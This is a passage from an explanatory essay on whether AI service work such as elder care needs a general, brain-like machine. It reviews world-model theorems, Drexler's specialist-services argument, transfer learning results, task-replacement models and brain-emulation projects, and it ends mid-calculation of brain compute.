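Richens and colleagues tried the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most 5 possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of random exploration, from 500 to 10,000 steps. They then reconstructed the transition probabilities using a simplified set of either-or questions. With questions of depth up to 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. Raising the maximum depth to 600 reduced the error for the more experienced agents only to 0.031, so by then the main limit was what the agents had learned.

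The researchers also measured the greatest depth n at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. The average error fell roughly as 1/√n, as the theorem would suggest. The theorem did not strictly apply, because every agent failed completely at some goals and so had a worst-case failure rate of δ = 1, for which the theorem guarantees nothing. In practice, good average performance was enough for the error to fall this way.

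The agents in this experiment already planned with explicit world models. The reconstruction procedure used only their choices, so the experiment shows that the questions can recover an existing model, but it does not show that an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) has since proved a version of the theorem for average performance that also covers agents that choose partly at random. One part of the limit on the average error shrinks as the number of attempts grows, but the other is proportional to the average failure rate and does not shrink. In this version, longer goals cannot make up for poor performance.

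### Immediate outcomes and narrow tasks

An agent is *myopic* if it pursues only outcomes that must follow directly from its first action. Theorem 2 of Richens and colleagues shows that a myopic agent needs no world model, even if it always makes the best choice. It needs only a list of the best action for each state and each set of acceptable outcomes. The same list would be optimal if every action had the same effect, and in that case any given transition probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so the agent's choices cannot narrow that probability down. For example, a robot that has to silence an alarm at once must know which button is most likely to work, but not whether that button works 30% or 90% of the time.

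Some narrow service tasks are nearly myopic. A program that sends each customer to the right department makes one choice and gets one immediate result, so these theorems give no reason to expect a world model inside it. Driving a single bus route is also a narrow job, but an action can have consequences many steps later. Theorem 1 does not settle that case either, because it applies only to agents that are competent at a family of goals that together test every transition. Nayebi makes the general point that tasks can force an agent to keep a distinction only if they test it, so bus driving could require a model of traffic but not of things that don't affect the driving.

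*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that goals with two alternatives are enough, rather than every goal of depth n. One such goal is to have the valve either hold r times in a row or fail s times in a row. For agents that don't choose at random and have δ below ½, the error then falls in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in Theorem 1. These are still strange goals for a job, since no employer wants the valve to fail. Real work does contain comparable choices, such as whether the robot should attempt a repair or fetch help, but it doesn't systematically test every transition.

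A collection of specialists with a dispatcher also counts as one agent in these proofs, because it takes in a history and a goal and produces an action. If the collection performs well enough as a whole, it must contain a world model, even if no single specialist does. Theorem 1 therefore leaves open whether the agent is one versatile machine or a well-coordinated collection.

### Adapting to changed surroundings

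Theorem 1 is about new goals in an environment that stays the same, but a carer also has to cope with changes in the environment, such as when a doctor prescribes a new medicine. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that adapting to a wide enough range of such changes requires a causal model, which represents what affects what and so can be used to predict the results of changing something.

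Suppose Rodney's restless nights and bad moods tend to occur together, and a robot has to predict his mood from how he slept. In ordinary weeks the correlation is enough. Then his doctor prescribes a tablet that makes him sleep well. If poor sleep causes the bad moods, the robot should now predict better moods, but if the bad moods cause the poor sleep, his sleep no longer helps predict his mood. The records from ordinary weeks fit both explanations, so a robot that predicts well after any such change must have the direction of cause and effect right.

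The proof again finds the points at which the agent's best decision switches, this time as the questioner varies a mixture of changes to the environment. If the agent always makes the best decision, these points determine the causal model exactly, except in finely balanced special cases. A slightly worse agent yields an approximate model, which has an error proportional to the agent's shortfall and may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions after the environment changes.

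In the later paper, Richens and colleagues combine the two results and conclude that coping with changes to an environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. However, the causal theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, so it applies to predicting Rodney's mood but not to lifting him out of bed. The theorem also assumes a good decision rule for each change, so it doesn't cover noticing that something has changed.

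### When part of the world is hidden

Full observation is an unrealistic assumption for most service work. A carer who arrives at noon cannot see whether Rodney took his tablet at breakfast. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know in such cases, and both 2026 papers address this question.

Cifuentes first extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The extension requires δ below ½, because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker, with the limit on the error rising from 0.06 to about 0.14 when p = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and n = 51.

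Cifuentes then shows that this version still holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually complete all the attempts, and it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. Only its first decision matters, and that decision depends on p.

The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true state of the world. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, an agent can perform perfectly without encoding any of the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that penalising delay might make the theorem false. This is a serious limitation for paid work, where speed usually matters.

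Nayebi states the goals as bets on what the agent will observe if it carries out certain actions. Suppose the robot must bet on whether it will find today's tablet if it opens the pill box. On one morning it saw Rodney take the tablet, and the chance of finding it is 0.1. On another it saw him leave the tablet, and the chance is 0.9. The kitchen now looks the same either way, so a robot without memory must treat the two mornings alike. If it always bets that the tablet is there, it does as well as possible on the second morning but succeeds only a ninth as often as possible on the first. On average, it falls 44% short of the best possible success rate, as it would by tossing a coin. Nayebi generalises this into a proof that an agent can keep its failure rate low only if it remembers whatever would reverse a confident bet.

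An agent can choose correctly in these bets without knowing exact probabilities, since it should bet on the event whether the chance is 60% or 90%. To recover the probabilities, Nayebi adds choices between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and varies those odds.

### From a world model to a brain

Theorem 1 applies to any agent that performs well enough, whatever its design. In the experiment, a complete world model was a table of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, many of them zero. The theorem therefore does not support the copy reading. It also sets no minimum amount of computation, so it does not support the scale reading. The results support part of the faculties reading, because they derive the need for prediction and memory from performance without relying on the human example. They do not prove a need for most of the other faculties on the list.

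Nayebi comes closest to addressing the architecture reading. One result is that an agent's memory must track background conditions that reverse the best answer to the same question. If Rodney's silence usually means that he is content but means that he is distressed in the weeks after a bereavement, the robot's memory has to track whether he was recently bereaved. Nayebi compares the function of such lasting internal variables to that of emotions, without claiming that the machine would feel anything. Another result, on what the paper calls "informational modularity", is that the agent must keep the distinctions that each group of tasks needs. It does not have to store them in separate parts, so the result does not imply anything like the specialised regions of a brain.

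Nayebi also proves that two agents that do almost perfectly on the same tests must remember the same distinctions, provided that neither remembers more than the tests require. Each agent's memory could then be translated into the other's. Nayebi connects this with experiments that found similarities between artificial networks and the brain areas for vision, hearing, movement and language. If the result applied to a human carer and a robot, both would keep track of the same facts about Rodney. Their mechanisms could still differ completely, since a written log and a brain can record the same facts. The memory condition is also hard to meet, because a human carer remembers a great deal that the job doesn't require.

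## Arguments that a set of specialists is enough

### A service that builds other services

The world-model theorem applies to a well-coordinated collection of specialists as much as to one versatile machine, so people who prefer the collection can accept it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes how such a collection might come to cover all human work. He calls it "Comprehensive AI Services". A service here is a bounded task that an AI system performs for a person or for another system, such as translating a sentence or planning a route. The core of the argument is short:

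1. Progress in AI will allow machines to take over all human tasks, a few at a time.
2. Developing a new AI system consists of human tasks.
3. Machines will therefore be able to develop new AI systems.

A collection that includes this development service can fill its own gaps. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points on a map, with similar tasks close together and each service covering a patch. If Rodney needs something that no service covers, the development service can train a new specialist, though the first customer has to wait and somebody has to pay for the data and computing. Slower, more expensive research systems handle harder cases. A dispatcher could describe each task and service by a long list of numbers and choose the service whose numbers are closest to the task's. The online retailer Alibaba already matches products to customers this way. Drexler concludes that the whole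 collection would amount to general artificial intelligence, although it would not act as a single agent.

Drexler's model is the division of labour in a company. Chemists, accountants and sales staff learn their subjects separately and at the same time, because the subjects have little to do with one another. Drexler sees hardly any benefit in merging their daily work in one machine. He also separates building a system from using it. A translation program does not need to include the tools for developing translation programs, and engineers can test a finished product thoroughly before anyone relies on it.

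A narrow task can require broad knowledge. Drexler expects a translation service to improve if it knows a lot about psychology, history and chemistry. A service that only decided what Rodney should eat might likewise have to know about his illnesses, habits and pride. Replacing one general worker with many specialists may therefore save less than it seems to, because several specialists may each need many of the faculties on the checklist.

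The development service is the most demanding part of the collection. It has to interpret what a customer wants, ask for clarification, predict what people will approve of, and build and test something that works. A defender of the synthetic brain could say that Drexler has only moved the general mind from the carer to the carer's manufacturer. Drexler answers that development also divides into narrower jobs, such as choosing a network design or a training method. He may be right, but his first premise already assumes that machines can take over every human task. His argument therefore shows that a fully automated world need not contain a single general mind, without showing that specialists can get us to full automation. Training a new specialist also takes time, so it can't help a robot deal with an unexpected problem in the middle of a task, such as finding wet pyjamas while lifting someone.

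### Humans as specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv defend specialisation by arguing that people are specialists too. They say that evolution made us good at seeing, walking and handling objects, and that we seem general to ourselves because we don't notice what we can't do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, who plays much worse than programs that are not especially hard to write.

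Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. He holds that the human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, so even if the brain has this ability in principle, a real person can deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

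This disagreement hardly matters for service work. People created these jobs for one another, so the jobs fall within the small range of problems that people are good at. A machine could be very bad at everything outside that range and still pass Nilsson's employment test. If humans are specialists, one such specialist can still learn to nurse, cook and drive a bus, so human specialization is no reason to build three machines instead of one.

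Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI as the goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns something new, since a list of skills to test would never end. Employers have good reason to care about speed of learning, because menus, software and customers keep changing. But a system that could learn any human job would still be general in what it can learn, even if it could not already do every job. The four researchers reject the word "general" mainly because people can do only a small part of all possible tasks.

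Their proposal also includes much of what a general agent would have. They want world models so that a system can plan for unfamiliar tasks, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues independently supports this. They also want a hierarchy of varied modules, partly because, they say, the brain is itself "a system of systems". They do not insist on any particular architecture, but a machine with perception, a world model, planning and fast learning partly satisfies the faculties reading, even if its makers call it specialised.

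### What the No Free Lunch theorem covers

Goldfeder and colleagues support specialisation with the No Free Lunch theorem, citing a 1997 paper by Wolpert and Macready. In the theorem's usual form, all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when their results are averaged over every possible problem with equal weight, so no method can be the best for every problem.

Suppose a robot records for six days whether Rodney wants tea at breakfast, then has to predict the seventh. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns for the week, and exactly two fit any six-day record, one with tea on the seventh day and one without. If both count equally, every rule for predicting the seventh day is right half the time, whether the rule is "he will do what he usually does" or "he will do the opposite".

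Nobody would choose the second rule for a real person, because habits tend to continue. The rules perform equally well under the theorem only because it gives worlds without habits as much weight as worlds with them. Service jobs all take place in one world, where customers speak a common language, dropped cups break, and most people dislike waiting. A single learning method that exploits these regularities can do better than other methods in every job. The theorem is a good objection to the idea of a machine that excels at every computable task, which is one of the ideas Goldfeder and colleagues argue against, but it gives little reason to prefer forty specialists to one machine for forty jobs in a care home.

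They also make a simpler argument about resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better. But service tasks are finite in number, and the argument assumes that learning one task doesn't help with the others. If ten jobs each take 10 units of training, and 6 of those units teach things common to all ten, such as understanding speech, ten separate specialists would need 100 units. One system that learned the common part once would need 6 + 10 × 4 = 46. If the jobs had nothing in common, the single system would save nothing, and if they interfered with one another, it might need more than 100.

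### When one task helps or harms another

Researchers call it *positive transfer* when training on one task improves performance on another, and *negative transfer* when it makes performance worse. Negative transfer happens because the tasks share weights. An adjustment that reduces the error on one task can increase it on another, and a network may be too small to hold what all its tasks require.

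*UniDex-ViTac* (2026) contains a clear case in which training one network on many objects hurt performance. The researchers trained ten simulated specialists to manipulate one object each, such as a sugar box, for 1,000 rounds per specialist. They also trained a single network on all ten objects for 10,000 rounds, with the same settings. The specialists succeeded in about 94% of attempts on average, while the single network finished its training at 56%. Another general network, trained on the specialists' successful attempts, reached 68.3%. Comparing this network with the specialists is less fair to the generalist, because it had only the sensory information that a real robot would have, and the specialists had more.

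Training a model on one kind of office work can improve its performance on others. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) trained a model in a simulated customer-support workplace. The model's results then improved by 7.4% on a separate test of retail customer service, in which it has to look up records and apply the shop's policies during a conversation. The training also helped with different work, including grading coursework and keeping stock lists consistent across databases. It probably carried over because all these tasks involve reading instructions, finding information and using software tools in the right order, whereas gripping a tin and gripping a box may require different finger movements.

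Physical work does not always favour specialists. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports that robot specialists did slightly better than networks trained on many tasks, but that one of its methods needed 2.9 times fewer training steps to improve a single network on 16 tasks than to improve 16 specialists separately. Careful selection of data can also reduce the interference. In *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026), ordinary training on data pooled from five sources lost 3.4 percentage points on one set of tasks compared with specialist training, but a method that gave more weight to useful data lost only 0.6. In *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025), a controller trained on several humanoid robots could get one of them up after a fall, which that robot's own specialist never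 learned to do.

Engineers can also put the specialists inside one network. Drexler describes a translation system in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts developed their specialities during training, without anyone assigning them. Goldfeder and colleagues regard such designs as an admission that uniform networks have limits, but one could equally say that the designs make a single general system practical. Whether such a system counts as one machine or many depends partly on where one draws the boundary around a machine.

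### Replacing a job one task at a time

If specialists take over service work, some tasks will go before others. The marketing scholars Huang and Rust, in *Artificial Intelligence in Service*, proposed in 2018 that machines replace tasks, not whole jobs, and do so in a predictable order. They divide service work among four kinds of intelligence, which a call-centre job illustrates:

- *mechanical*: giving scripted answers to simple questions;
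- *analytical*: working out what the customer's problem is;
- *intuitive*: understanding from the context why the customer is complaining;
- *empathetic*: calming the customer down.

In their model, Huang and Rust assume that machines begin mechanical tasks at time 0, analytical tasks at T₁, intuitive tasks at T₂ and empathetic tasks at T₃. Once machines begin a kind of task, the human jobs in it shrink at a constant rate k, so the fraction of mechanical jobs left is e^(−kt), the fraction of analytical jobs left after T₁ is e^(−k(t−T₁)), and so on. If k is 0.1 a year, the stages are ten years apart, and there are equal numbers of jobs of each kind at the start, the analytical share of the remaining jobs rises from 25% to 30% after ten years. After twenty years it drops to 15%, and intuitive and empathetic jobs make up 40% each. Huang and Rust therefore predicted that analytical skills would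 first gain and then lose importance. In a short article on the theory, they advised business schools to emphasise intuition and empathy, which they expected machines to master last.

The order of the four stages is an assumption, and language models have not developed in that order. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared written replies to patients. In 13 of them, raters judged the chatbots' replies to be significantly more empathetic than those of doctors, nurses or other staff. Across the 13 studies with usable data, the pooled difference in the chatbots' favour was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. Most of the chatbots were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old.

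These results concern the wording of replies, not care as a whole. The raters judged only text, and usually were not the patients who had asked the questions. All but one of the studies used an unvalidated measure of empathy. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites research by Rubin and colleagues, covering nine studies and 6,282 participants, in which readers found the same AI-written replies more empathetic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. A company that tells its customers they are talking to a machine may therefore lose some of the advantage that the blinded comparisons found.

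Even so, machines could write a comforting message well before they could do many jobs that Huang and Rust classed as mostly mechanical, such as waiting at tables. The likely reason is Moravec's paradox, which Goldfeder and colleagues mention. Skills such as walking and grasping feel easy to us because evolution has refined them for so long, but they are hard for computers. The divide between work that consists of words and work that involves moving things has mattered more than the divide between kinds of intelligence. One language model can now do some of the analytical, intuitive and empathetic parts of a call-centre job, so the job did not need a separate specialist for each.

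In *Can Companies Create a Machine That Feels and Cares?*, Huang and Rust (2024) describe generative AI as a new generation of "feeling AI". They add that it can misread vague or dishonest customers and tends to give generic advice. In 2018 they suggested that it may not matter how a machine produces its displays of emotion. They now say that a lasting emotional connection requires a machine with enough self-awareness to distinguish itself from the customer and the company. If they are right, the part of service work that involves long-term relationships needs one more human-like faculty, but they present no evidence that customers could tell whether a machine had it.

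### Forty tasks in a shift

Specialists that are each very reliable can still make an unreliable worker when combined. Suppose a shift consists of 40 tasks, each done by a specialist, and failures are independent. If each specialist succeeds with probability p, the chance that a shift needs no human help is p⁴⁰. At 99% per task, that is 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67, so about a third of shifts need help. At 95% per task, only 13% of shifts need no help. For 95% of shifts to need no help, each specialist would have to succeed about 99.87% of the time.

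The dispatcher can fail too. If it picks the right specialist 99% of the time, and the specialist then succeeds 99% of the time, only 45% of shifts need no help. Real failures are not independent, which can raise this figure. For example, a power cut that stops ten tasks at once affects only one shift, whereas ten separate faults could affect ten shifts.

The same calculation applies to one general machine that does all 40 tasks. The general machine might be better at correcting its own mistakes, because a specialist with no knowledge beyond its own task is less likely to detect that it has put the tablets in the wrong room. If the general machine detected and corrected half of its mistakes, its success rate would rise from 99% to 99.5% per task, and the proportion of smooth shifts would rise from 67% to 82%.

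When the list of tasks is known in advance, choosing among them may not require much intelligence. *TabAgent* (2026) replaces part of a customer-service agent's large language model with small classifiers that rank the available tools, so the agent has to consider only the most promising ones. In one test, the classifiers ranked 67 tools. They learned to do this from records of general language models at work. *UniDex-ViTac* did the reverse, training a generalist on the successes of specialists.

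Unforeseen tasks, such as the wet pyjamas, are harder, because a dispatcher acts only when it receives a request. Drexler's collection includes services that monitor other services and collect feedback from users, but someone has to decide what they should look for. The alternatives are to put a general model in charge of the specialists, much as Nilsson imagined, or to hand the cases that the machines cannot handle to a person, which is called escalation. Drexler expects that escalation will often be economical. It keeps the machines simple, but the system then relies on a human for general intelligence.

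### Changing the task instead of the machine

A dishwasher cleans plates without copying the way a person stands at a sink, looks for dirt and scrubs. It holds the plates in racks and sprays them all with hot water, whether they are dirty or not, which removes the need to see the dirt and most of the need for dexterity. A person still has to load the machine, a smaller task that remains difficult for robots.

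Employers can also redesign the job or the room. Huang and Rust describe the touch screens on which McDonald's customers enter their own orders, so no machine has to understand speech over the noise of the restaurant. A care home could install level floors, identical cupboards and beds with built-in hoists. If such changes removed 20 of the 40 tasks in a shift, the same specialists, with a 99% success rate on each task, would finish 82% of shifts without help instead of 67%.

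Redesign weakens the claim that a brain is necessary, because it can change what a job requires. It also has drawbacks. The touch screen gives part of the waiter's work to the customer. Rodney wants to stay in his own house, which was not built for robots, and he may not want a hoist over his bed. Some work is also hard to redesign because the customer is paying for human contact. A care home can make lifting safer with better equipment, but it cannot remove the conversation during the lift and still offer the same service.

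### From desk work to machine work

The main opposing argument is that a general machine would make most specialists unnecessary, even for physical work, because a machine that could do everything a person can do remotely would have to plan, reason about space, predict how objects behave, act in real time and keep learning. People use the same abilities to drive a crane or control a robot arm from a distance, and they can often manage unfamiliar controls within hours and master them within months. A machine with equal abilities should therefore be able to learn most machine operation, and engineers could copy what it learned to every machine of the same kind.

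Workers who wear a simple split-hook prosthesis, with almost no sense of touch, can weld and do farm work, which provides some support for this view. Their intelligence evidently makes up for a good deal of missing dexterity.

The argument is weaker when it moves from desk work to operating machines. Bookkeeping and drafting letters do not require acting in real time, so the premise is true only if desk work includes jobs such as remote driving, in which case the premise already assumes part of the conclusion. A person learning to operate a crane also draws on decades of experience of moving their body and lifting things, which no desk job taught. Large models also respond too slowly to control fingers directly. Several current robots combine a generalist, a slower model that decides what to do, with a specialist, a fast controller for the movements. This combination may well be enough for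 much of the work in Rodney's house, and designers can build it without following the organisation of the brain.

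## What brain measurement and simulation show

On the copy reading, a robot carer would need something like a human carer's brain. Researchers are trying to build models of brains, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people in the world work on this directly.

Like Rapaport, they distinguish simulating a brain from emulating it, but they add that an emulation reproduces the internal causes of behaviour only at a chosen level of detail. A model can therefore emulate whole neurons without tracking their molecules. Their example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one, because the diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. An emulation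 would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect the diary model to fail in new situations, which would be a serious fault in a carer. But their prediction concerns a model that learned from one narrow record, and other machines that don't emulate a brain can learn from much more.

### From brain tissue to a running model

An emulation project has five steps:

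1. *Scan.* Researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope.
2. *Reconstruct.* Software aligns the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. They connect at synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.
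3. *Assign parameters.* Modellers set the strength of each synapse and the way each neuron responds to its inputs, preferably using recordings from living animals.
4. *Run.* A computer calculates the activity of all the neurons from one moment to the next.
5. *Validate.* The modellers compare this activity with recordings that they did not use earlier. They also connect the model to a simulated or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

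Mapping has advanced furthest. Complete connectomes exist for the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. In the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed volume is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

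Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that checking the tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that better software has since reduced the cost of checking to about that of imaging, at least for samples of a cubic millimetre. They see no fundamental obstacle to mapping a mammal's brain, since preserved tissue can stay under the microscope for as long as the work takes.

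Assigning parameters is harder, because it requires recordings from an animal that is alive and preferably moving. Nobody has recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best results cover about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and half of the worm's neurons. These recordings usually take 1 to 30 measurements a second, which is too slow to catch many individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult. They plan to learn in small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then apply that rule to larger brains that researchers can map but not fully record.

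Such a rule may not be simple. Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not travel as expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond the synapse. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Some of the wiring may therefore matter little for behaviour, but nobody yet knows which parts a faithful model could leave out.

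### Worms and fish

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Researchers published its first connectome in 1986, so modellers have had longer to work on it than on any other animal. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls, but its neurons drove the body without receiving feedback from it.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, added the feedback. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, including 14 types of channel that carry electrical current, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm crawls in zigzags towards an attractive chemical. Removing its synapses disrupted the crawling, so the simulated nervous system contributes to the movement. But Zhao and colleagues searched for connection strengths that reproduced recorded activity rather than measuring each one, and many other combinations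 might have reproduced it too.

A real worm also learns to associate smells with food, changes its search strategy when food disappears, and sleeps. Thirty-eight years after the first connectome, BAAIWorm reproduced one behaviour using fewer than half of the worm's neurons. This is a reason not to assume that a wiring diagram soon leads to a working copy, although for much of that time researchers lacked the tools to record or stimulate many of the neurons.

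Simeon and colleagues tried to predict the worm's neural activity without modelling its causes. They trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, which predicted activity fairly well for up to about 20 seconds. Errors fell steadily as the data grew. If this trend continued, predicting about two minutes of activity would require recordings from some 8,400 worms. In the terms used above, this is a simulation of the nervous system, not an emulation.

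Brain models can also control real machines. Liu and colleagues put a model of the larval zebrafish's visual and swimming circuits into a robot, which held its position in moving water using only its cameras. This shows that engineers can make practical use of a design taken from an animal, but not that holding a position requires that design.

### The "uploaded" fly

The adult fruit fly's brain contains about 140,000 neurons. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues turned its connectome, the map of its wiring, into a running model made of "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons. Each neuron has a voltage that rises or falls with incoming signals and drifts back to a resting level without them. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a brief pulse, called a spike, and resets. The model successfully predicted neural responses and the functions of circuits involved in feeding and grooming. This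 is good laboratory evidence that wiring determines a fair amount of what a small brain does, even when the neurons are modeled very simply.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, made a much larger claim when it released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes the announcement, and Carboncopies recounts how the chief executive, Michael Andregg, then seemed to confirm on social media that the company had "uploaded" a fly. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, objected publicly. He had told the company not to use the word "uploaded" without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

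The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The system combines the brain model of Shiu, who worked on the project, with a separate model of the visual system and a published virtual body with 87 joints. It repeats a cycle every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate particular sensory neurons, as when virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
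2. The brain model calculates the response.
3. The program reads a handful of "descending" neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "walk faster".
4. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, carry out the instructions, and the movement changes what the fly senses next.

The team compares these few neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let an observer predict the car's path without a model of the engine. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and about 33,000 other neurons in its nerve cord, which Eon left out. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. Vision has little influence on the simulated fly's behaviour, and learning, hunger and hormones are largely absent. Eon warns that the results don't prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a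 fly does.

Two weeks after the announcement, a University of Washington group responded with a deliberately absurd experiment, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In *The digital sphinx*, the group connected a network based on the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They kept the worm network fixed and trained two ordinary neural networks, one to feed information into it and one to turn its activity into leg movements. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. Convincing behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a brain model is right, since the trained components around it may produce most of that behaviour.

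The scientists who reviewed the preprint agreed with the warning but wanted stronger proof. One asked the group to replace the worm's connectome with a shuffled or random network to show whether the connectome contributed anything. Another pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically, so their circuits may have supplied a useful rhythm, and that the method might fail for behaviour such as visual navigation. Eon also chose the links between brain and body by hand instead of training them. The experiment therefore does not refute Eon's model in particular, but it shows that a convincing test would need evidence that the fly behaves worse with the wrong brain.

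### Mouse-sized and human-sized models

Larger simulations have tested computing more than behaviour. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of the whole mouse cortex by the institute and its Japanese partners. The model has nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, and it follows electrical currents through the branches of each neuron. The researchers ran it on the supercomputer Fugaku in 2025 and reproduced a resting state, with no body and no task. GeekWire reports that it ran 32 times slower than real time. At that speed, simulating an eight-hour shift would take almost eleven days.

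Simpler and smaller models run much faster. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes earlier specialised hardware that ran a standard model of a small patch of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons, at 20 times real-time speed. Speed matters because animals take hours or days to learn, and a researcher studying learning in a model must be able to simulate periods that long.

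The largest recent simulation, reported in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), has 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Its overall layout came from brain scans, which divide the brain into small blocks of many neurons and show roughly how strongly the blocks connect. The program gave each block neurons in proportion to its volume of grey matter and drew the individual connections at random, using the measured strengths as probabilities.

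Even this supercomputer had trouble holding 100 trillion connections in memory, so Feng and colleagues avoided storing them. Whenever a neuron fires, the program can recreate its connections from the same random-number seed, use them and discard them. This works only if the connections never change, so the model cannot learn. Feng and colleagues explain that biologists don't yet know enough about learning at synapses to include it across a whole brain. The team compared firing patterns in a normal and an epileptic version of the network, but did not connect it to a body or give it a task.

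| Model | Neurons | Source of the wiring | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | 136 | worm connectome, with fitted strengths | crawling towards a chemical |
| Eon Systems' fly | about 140,000 | fly connectome | walking, turning, grooming and feeding, with trained body controllers |
| Allen Institute's mouse cortex | nearly 10 million | databases of cell types and connections between regions | none; resting activity |
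| CerebroSim | 86 billion | random connections guided by brain scans | none; resting activity |

The larger the model, the less its wiring is based on measurements of individual neurons, and the less it does. CerebroSim has the right number of neurons, but its wiring does not match any particular person's, so it would not have a carer's memories or skills even with a body. On the copy reading, the largest number in the table is therefore the least informative. If service work does require a copied brain, nobody is close to building a machine that can do it.

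### How much computing a brain does

The scale reading requires a figure for the brain's own computation, and published estimates differ enormously. The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early one. He started with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because programmers can imitate how it detects edges and motion. He estimated that a program would need about 10⁹ instructions a second to match it. The brain is roughly 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

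In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith calls this the functional method, which scales up from a part of the brain whose job machines can already do. He gives it limited weight because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and programs may not reproduce everything the retina does. He relies more on the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to perform the same tasks.

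A simple version of the mechanistic method multiplies three quantities: the number of synapses, the number of spikes that reach each synapse per second, and the number of arithmetic operations needed to calculate each spike's effect. With 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike a second and 10 operations per spike, the result is

10¹⁴ × 1 × 10 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

All of these inputs are uncertain. With a tenth as many spikes and one operation per spike, the estimate falls to 10¹³ FLOP/s. With ten times as many synapses and 100 operations per spike, it rises to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Because the uncertainties multiply, the estimates span a factor of 10,000, the same range that Carlsmith finds plausible.

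Energy helps to limit one of the inputs, because every spike uses fuel. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a resting fly's brain consumes about 5.1 × 10¹² molecules of ATP, the fuel of living cells, each second. A spike costs roughly 9 × 10⁶ of them. Dividing the supply among 140,000 neurons gives

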